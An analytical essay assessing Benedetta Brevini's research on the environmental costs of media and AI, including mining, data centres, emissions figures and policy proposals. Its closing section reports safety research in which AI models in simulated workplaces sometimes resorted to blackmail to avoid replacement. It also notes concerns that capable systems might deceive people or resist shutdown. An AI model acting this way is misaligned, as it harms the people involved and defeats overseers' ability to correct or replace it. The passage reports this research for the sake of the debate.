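Brevini and Murdock wanted their colleagues to study the physical side of media as well as its content. They complained that media scholars had written at length about texts, companies and audiences, but very little about what the equipment was made of and where it went after use. Counting the newspaper articles that accept climate science, for example, doesn't measure the metals mined for readers' phones or the coal burned to power data centres.

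Richard Maxwell and Toby Miller had made the point before them in *Greening the Media* (2012), which followed information technology through its life cycle to disposal and showed how it adds to the ecological crisis. Brevini calls their work "pioneering", and they wrote a chapter for *Carbon Capitalism and Communication*. It appears in the part titled "Toxic Technologies", with a chapter on waste in Beijing and one by Vincent Mosco on the next stage of the internet. Mosco observed that when people move their files from a memory stick to the cloud, the companies storing the files need more electricity to run their servers and more water to cool them.

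Brevini has described the collection as the first book to put the climate crisis at the centre of the political economy of communication. Murdock made the narrower and more defensible claim that it was the first to cover public debate, consumerism and physical damage together.

In their 2019 article, Murdock and Brevini place the main responsibility for the environmental damage caused by phones on manufacturers, who choose the materials and often design products that people will soon have to replace. Much of the damage comes from mining, assembly and transport, before anyone buys the phone. Users are still responsible for the energy they consume, but changing their habits would leave most of the supply chain unchanged.

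The two authors also criticised the public broadcasting tradition, which both had defended. They wrote that public broadcasters had relied on the same destructive equipment and energy as commercial ones, and that policymakers had overlooked this. Brevini's own standard, PSB 2.0, also seems not to have addressed the problem.

In the 2017 book, Brevini and Murdock called for research on the energy, water and other resources that digital systems need for "production, transportation and use", and on the waste they leave behind. Brevini later applied this supply-chain argument to AI, in a framework covering mining, energy use and disposal. *Carbon capitalism, communication, and Artificial Intelligence*, a later handbook chapter by Brevini and Doctor, takes its title from the book.

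## The environmental costs of artificial intelligence, from 2020

Brevini first made this argument about AI in "Black boxes, not green", a 2020 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*. Critics often call AI a black box because outsiders cannot see how it reaches its results. Brevini complained that public debate ignored the energy, materials and waste involved. Her short book *Is AI Good for the Planet?* (2021) proposed a framework for studying them, which she calls an eco-political economy of AI.

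Much of her later writing restates and updates the book. *Myths, techno solutionism and artificial intelligence* (Brevini, 2023) contrasts the hype about AI with its environmental costs. Another chapter from 2023, on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, also appeared in Portuguese as *Inteligência Artificial, Soluções Artificiais* (Brevini, 2024). She also wrote chapters for *Artificial intelligence labour and society* (2024), a collection from the European Trade Union Institute, and for d'Haenens, De Nolf and Zaman's *AI* (2025), a book of essays from the University of Leuven.

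Brevini published the most detailed version of the framework, *Between Power and Nature*, on 18 January 2026. According to its author note, she was then working on another book for Polity, "Communication Systems, Technology and the Climate Emergency". There is no evidence yet that it has come out.

### The magic wand

Brevini starts from the premise that companies and governments present AI as a "magic wand" for society's biggest problems, a phrase she used in an undated interview, The Syllabus' *Benedetta Brevini on the AI sublime bubble*. Her main example was a 2018 report in which the World Economic Forum promised that AI would help with climate change, biodiversity, water and air pollution.

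Brevini borrows Vincent Mosco's idea that every new technology has a "sublime" phase, when people expect it to transform society and forget that the last one did not. The internet had this phase in the 1990s. Now enthusiasts describe AI as inevitable, disruptive and efficient, and once this view becomes common sense, it is hard to ask what harm AI does. In her talk *Is AI good for the planet?*, she compared this image of AI to a "benevolent deity".

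Language such as "cloud" also hides the equipment by making it sound weightless, so Brevini tries to picture data centres as dusty and noisy. She defines AI as a set of machines and infrastructures that use up scarce resources and need energy to compute. Most definitions start from what AI can do, such as reasoning or recognising images, and leave out the machines and the resources they use.

Brevini argues that treating AI as a magic wand protects the existing economy. If AI can predict fires and help farmers adapt, governments can put off harder decisions, such as leaving fossil fuels in the ground. She finds the same attitude in *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), which treats climate change as mainly a technological problem that doesn't require limits on growth.

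Brevini explains well who would benefit from such a delay, but she does not identify a government that postponed climate policy because it was counting on AI. She also relies on technology herself, telling The Syllabus that solar and ocean energy already make it possible to stop using fossil fuels. Her disagreement with the ecomodernists is therefore about whether technology can solve the problem without political decisions about extraction and growth.

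### From the mine to the dump

The framework covers AI's supply chain, beginning with mining. Computer hardware needs cobalt, copper, lithium and rare earths. In the Leuven book, Brevini describes small-scale cobalt miners who work without safety equipment and breathe dust that can cause asthma and a potentially fatal lung disease. In Chile's Atacama Desert, lithium producers use fresh water that local communities need. She borrows the term "technocolonialism" from Mirca Madianou, who coined it for digital projects in humanitarian work. Brevini uses it to describe how poorer countries, many of them former colonies, suffer the damage while richer ones get the devices.

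These harms are serious, but AI's share of them is unclear. Brevini cites a European Commission projection that EU demand for lithium will rise by 3,500% by 2050. She notes that this is mainly for batteries, most of which will go into electric cars. She nevertheless goes too far in the Portuguese chapter when she attributes the growing demand for minerals to AI.

The second stage covers training models and running them in data centres, which need electricity and usually water for cooling. Brevini reports that Microsoft's water consumption rose by 34% between 2021 and 2022, and that Google's data centres used 20% more. She links these increases to the launch of generative AI services. But ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so its users cannot have caused much of that year's rise. Training models before the launch may have contributed, along with the growth of ordinary cloud computing.

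The last stage is disposal. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, 82% more than in 2010, and richer countries send some of theirs to places such as Kenya. Brevini argues that AI makes this worse because data centres keep replacing their chips with newer ones. That is plausible, although AI servers are only a small part of the total, which also includes fridges, televisions and washing machines.

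Brevini adds questions about ownership and justice that an ordinary environmental audit would leave out. She takes four of them from the energy researchers Benjamin Sovacool and Björn-Ola Linnér, whose work examines who loses from climate policies. For example, if a company builds a data centre in a dry farming district, it may buy rights to water that used to be public (enclosure) after negotiating with the council in secret (exclusion). A nearby wetland may then shrink (encroachment), and poorer households may struggle with higher water bills (entrenchment).

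She also wants researchers to learn from Indigenous knowledge, including the Aboriginal and Māori idea that people are custodians of nature. So far the framework is more a list of what to examine than a method. It includes no way to weigh a damaged wetland against a tonne of carbon, and Brevini has not used it to calculate the total harm from any one AI system. According to notes on snurb.info (2025), she said at a 2025 conference in Singapore that a policy toolkit was still needed.

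### Testing the 284 tonnes

Brevini's best-known figure is 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that also counts other greenhouse gases. She says training a common language model can emit this much, about the same as five American cars over their lifetimes. She uses the figure in the 2023 and 2024 chapters and again in the January 2026 article. She takes it from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), but they calculated it for something much larger than one training run.

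The 284 tonnes were their estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a computer automatically tries out many model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had run such a search to improve the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Strubell and colleagues worked out the emissions as follows:

- Eight graphics chips and their computer draw about 1,515 watts, and the search would have taken them 274,120 hours.
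- Adding 58% for cooling and other overheads gives 656,347 kilowatt-hours.
- At the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that is 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

The same study put one ordinary training run of the large Transformer at 192 pounds, or 87 kilograms. Brevini's figure is more than 3,000 times higher.

The estimate for the search was also wrong. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated it from the hardware and data centre that Google had used and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Google's chips and data centre were more efficient than Strubell and colleagues had assumed, and the search had tested smaller versions of the models. Most of Patterson's team worked for Google, which had an interest in a low figure, but they had access to the company's records, while Strubell's team had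 only published information.

Emma Strubell later co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which lists the "five cars" claim among the common myths about AI. It also notes that developers of recent language models have reported emissions well above 284 tonnes.

In her Syllabus interview, Brevini compared emissions of 284,000 kilograms with 234 kilograms for a flight between Rome and London. The 234 kilograms must be one passenger's share, since a whole airliner emits many tonnes on that route. The larger figure therefore equals the emissions of about 1,214 passengers, or about eight full planes with 150 seats each. The table applies her comparison to the other figures.

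| Computing task | Source of estimate | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Passengers, Rome–London |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, large Transformer | Strubell and colleagues | 0.087 | less than 1 |
| Architecture search, first estimate | Strubell and colleagues | 284 | 1,214 |
| Same search, corrected | Patterson and colleagues | 3.2 | 14 |
| Google's Gemma models | Google, in Luccioni and colleagues | 1,248 | about 5,300 |
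| Meta's Llama 3 models | Meta, in Luccioni and colleagues | 11,390 | about 48,700 |

Brevini's number is therefore far too high for a common 2019 model and far too low for some large models companies have trained since. She could make her point better with the Llama figure, though it covers a family of models.

Her claim that training an algorithm was "much worse" than a flight also doesn't account for how many people use the result. A company trains a model once, and millions of people may use it. If a million people shared 284 tonnes, each would be responsible for 284 grams, about a thousandth of the emissions of the passenger in her comparison. Using the model produces further emissions, which may exceed those from training. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that 80–90% of machine-learning work consists of running finished models.

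In her chapter in the Leuven book, Brevini does not mention the 284-tonne figure, and she discusses the energy needed to run models as well as to train them. She uses the figure again in the January 2026 article, but its latest references are from 2024, so she may have written it before the chapter.

Her points about mining, waste, ownership and secrecy do not depend on the figure for emissions from training a model. For example, cobalt dust from mining is dangerous regardless of those emissions.

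### How much electricity data centres use

Brevini's older figures for data centres' electricity use are now too low. In the 2024 trade union chapter, she gave a figure of 200 terawatt-hours a year, citing sources from 2017 and 2018. The 2026 article gives 240–340 terawatt-hours for 2022. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimated about 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films.

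The 2024 chapter also repeats Greenpeace's 2011 claim that cloud computing used more electricity than India but less than Japan. Both countries used far more than 200 terawatt-hours even then, so the two claims cannot describe the same thing. Greenpeace probably counted telecommunications networks as well.

Brevini has long argued that greater efficiency would not keep up with demand, but for a time the evidence was against her. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues cited research showing that data centres' energy use had risen by only 6% since 2010, while their computing capacity had grown by 550%. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) described how better models, chips and locations had cut the emissions from one training task 747-fold in four years.

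But companies used the improvements to train bigger models and serve more people. In the Leuven book, Brevini cites the IEA's finding that data centres' electricity consumption has grown by 12% a year since 2017, four times as fast as electricity use overall. Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity, but they are concentrated in a few places. They already use 4% of Belgium's electricity, and this could reach 10% by 2035.

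### Whether AI can cut emissions

Brevini also describes several uses of AI that reduce emissions in the Portuguese chapter. The American company Treeswift maps forests with drones to monitor logging and the carbon stored in trees. Other systems forecast river flows or help electricity grids use more wind and solar power. Google's DeepMind said in 2016 that its AI had cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres by 40%. *Rethinking Sustainable AI* lists industry, building and transport as other possible areas of use, but concludes that sustainable AI is not the way to achieve real climate action.

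Brevini answers that a tool for managing environmental problems is not itself green. She also points out that technology companies sell AI to the oil industry, which is her best evidence that AI's effect on the climate depends on who buys it. ExxonMobil made an agreement with Microsoft, and Shell made one with the AI company C3. Brevini argues that efficiency in this business means more drilling.

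Luccioni and colleagues traced a popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% to the Boston Consulting Group, which had not published the underlying calculations. The IEA's 2025 report estimates more carefully that if industries widely adopted existing AI applications, they could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, which is more than data centres would emit. But the agency saw no sign that this would happen without further action. Brevini is right that governments should not count on these savings, though the potential is too large for them to ignore.

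### The engineers' objection and her proposals

In a *Q&A* with Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, Brevini said engineers often ask her why she connects AI to the whole global supply chain. In their view, the harms come from computing in general. A cobalt mine supplies phones and laptops too, and people would still need data centres if nobody used chatbots.

She replied that AI is embedded in that supply chain and is now driving its growth. She cited the surge in waste from Nvidia chips, which she blamed on the AI boom. Her argument is strong for new chips and data centres, which companies are buying largely for AI, but weaker for lithium, where most of the growth comes from cars. To fairly assess AI's share of each harm, researchers need data that companies mostly keep to themselves.

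Brevini's first proposal is therefore full supply-chain accounting. She wants AI products to carry a carbon footprint label that lists raw materials, energy and recycling options. She also wants government certificates that push data centres towards zero emissions. Manufacturers would also have to make devices last longer and supply spare parts. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) also supports environmental labels, partly because ambitious international regulation seems unrealistic at present.

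A label depends on information that major AI developers often do not disclose. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), ten major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclose none of the key information about environmental impact. Luccioni and colleagues found that in May 2025, 84% of language-model use on the platform OpenRouter was of models with no environmental disclosure. Brevini criticises the EU's AI Act for leaving environmental commitments voluntary. The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption for regulators, but not to publish it.

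She also calls for "green AI literacy", teaching data scientists to think about sustainability before they start computing. She told Context that researchers often say they had unlimited computing power and needed only a third of it. Her evidence is anecdotal, but such training would cost little.

Choosing which uses of AI society needs would be much harder. Brevini would keep medical diagnosis, for example, but questions whether anyone should use scarce water to turn a résumé into a poem. In the 2024 chapter she suggested banning products that need too much data and energy. But the same model in the same building can help a doctor and write the poem, so a regulator could not stop frivolous uses simply by switching off certain machines. Higher prices for water and electricity would discourage waste without anyone having to judge each request, though they would also favour users with more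 money.

Her most ambitious proposal is to take AI infrastructure away from the "digital lords" and make it public. She compares it to the BBC, which she says began as something too important to leave to the market. Radio manufacturers actually founded the BBC as a private company in 1922, and it became a public corporation in 1927. This history helps her case, because Britain turned a new, private communication system into a public one.

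Public ownership could give citizens a say in where data centres go and what they are for. Brevini asked a similar question in her work on PSB 2.0, about what public broadcasters owed their audiences online. Public ownership would not by itself reduce emissions, because a public data centre would need the same chips as a private one. The comparison with broadcasting is also limited, because the BBC serves one country, while the largest AI companies operate worldwide and spend far more than any broadcaster.

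### AI as a threat to humanity

In *Beyond Water and Energy Footprints*, the undated abstract of a keynote lecture in Vienna, Brevini wrote that "exaggerated, science fiction-like worlds" had often dominated public discussion of AI's harms. In these worlds, chatbots become sentient and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) threatens the human species. She welcomed the recent shift in discussion towards energy and water.

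Many researchers who take the threat seriously do not think it depends on sentience. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They worry that a very capable system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and deceive people or resist being switched off to achieve it.

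There is some experimental evidence for this. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The researchers designed the situations to leave few other options, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, let alone that humanity will lose control. But they make it harder to dismiss the concern as science fiction, and Brevini gives no argument against it in her abstract.

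Worrying about one danger of AI does not seem to make people forget the others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe but remained just as concerned about the harm AI is already doing.
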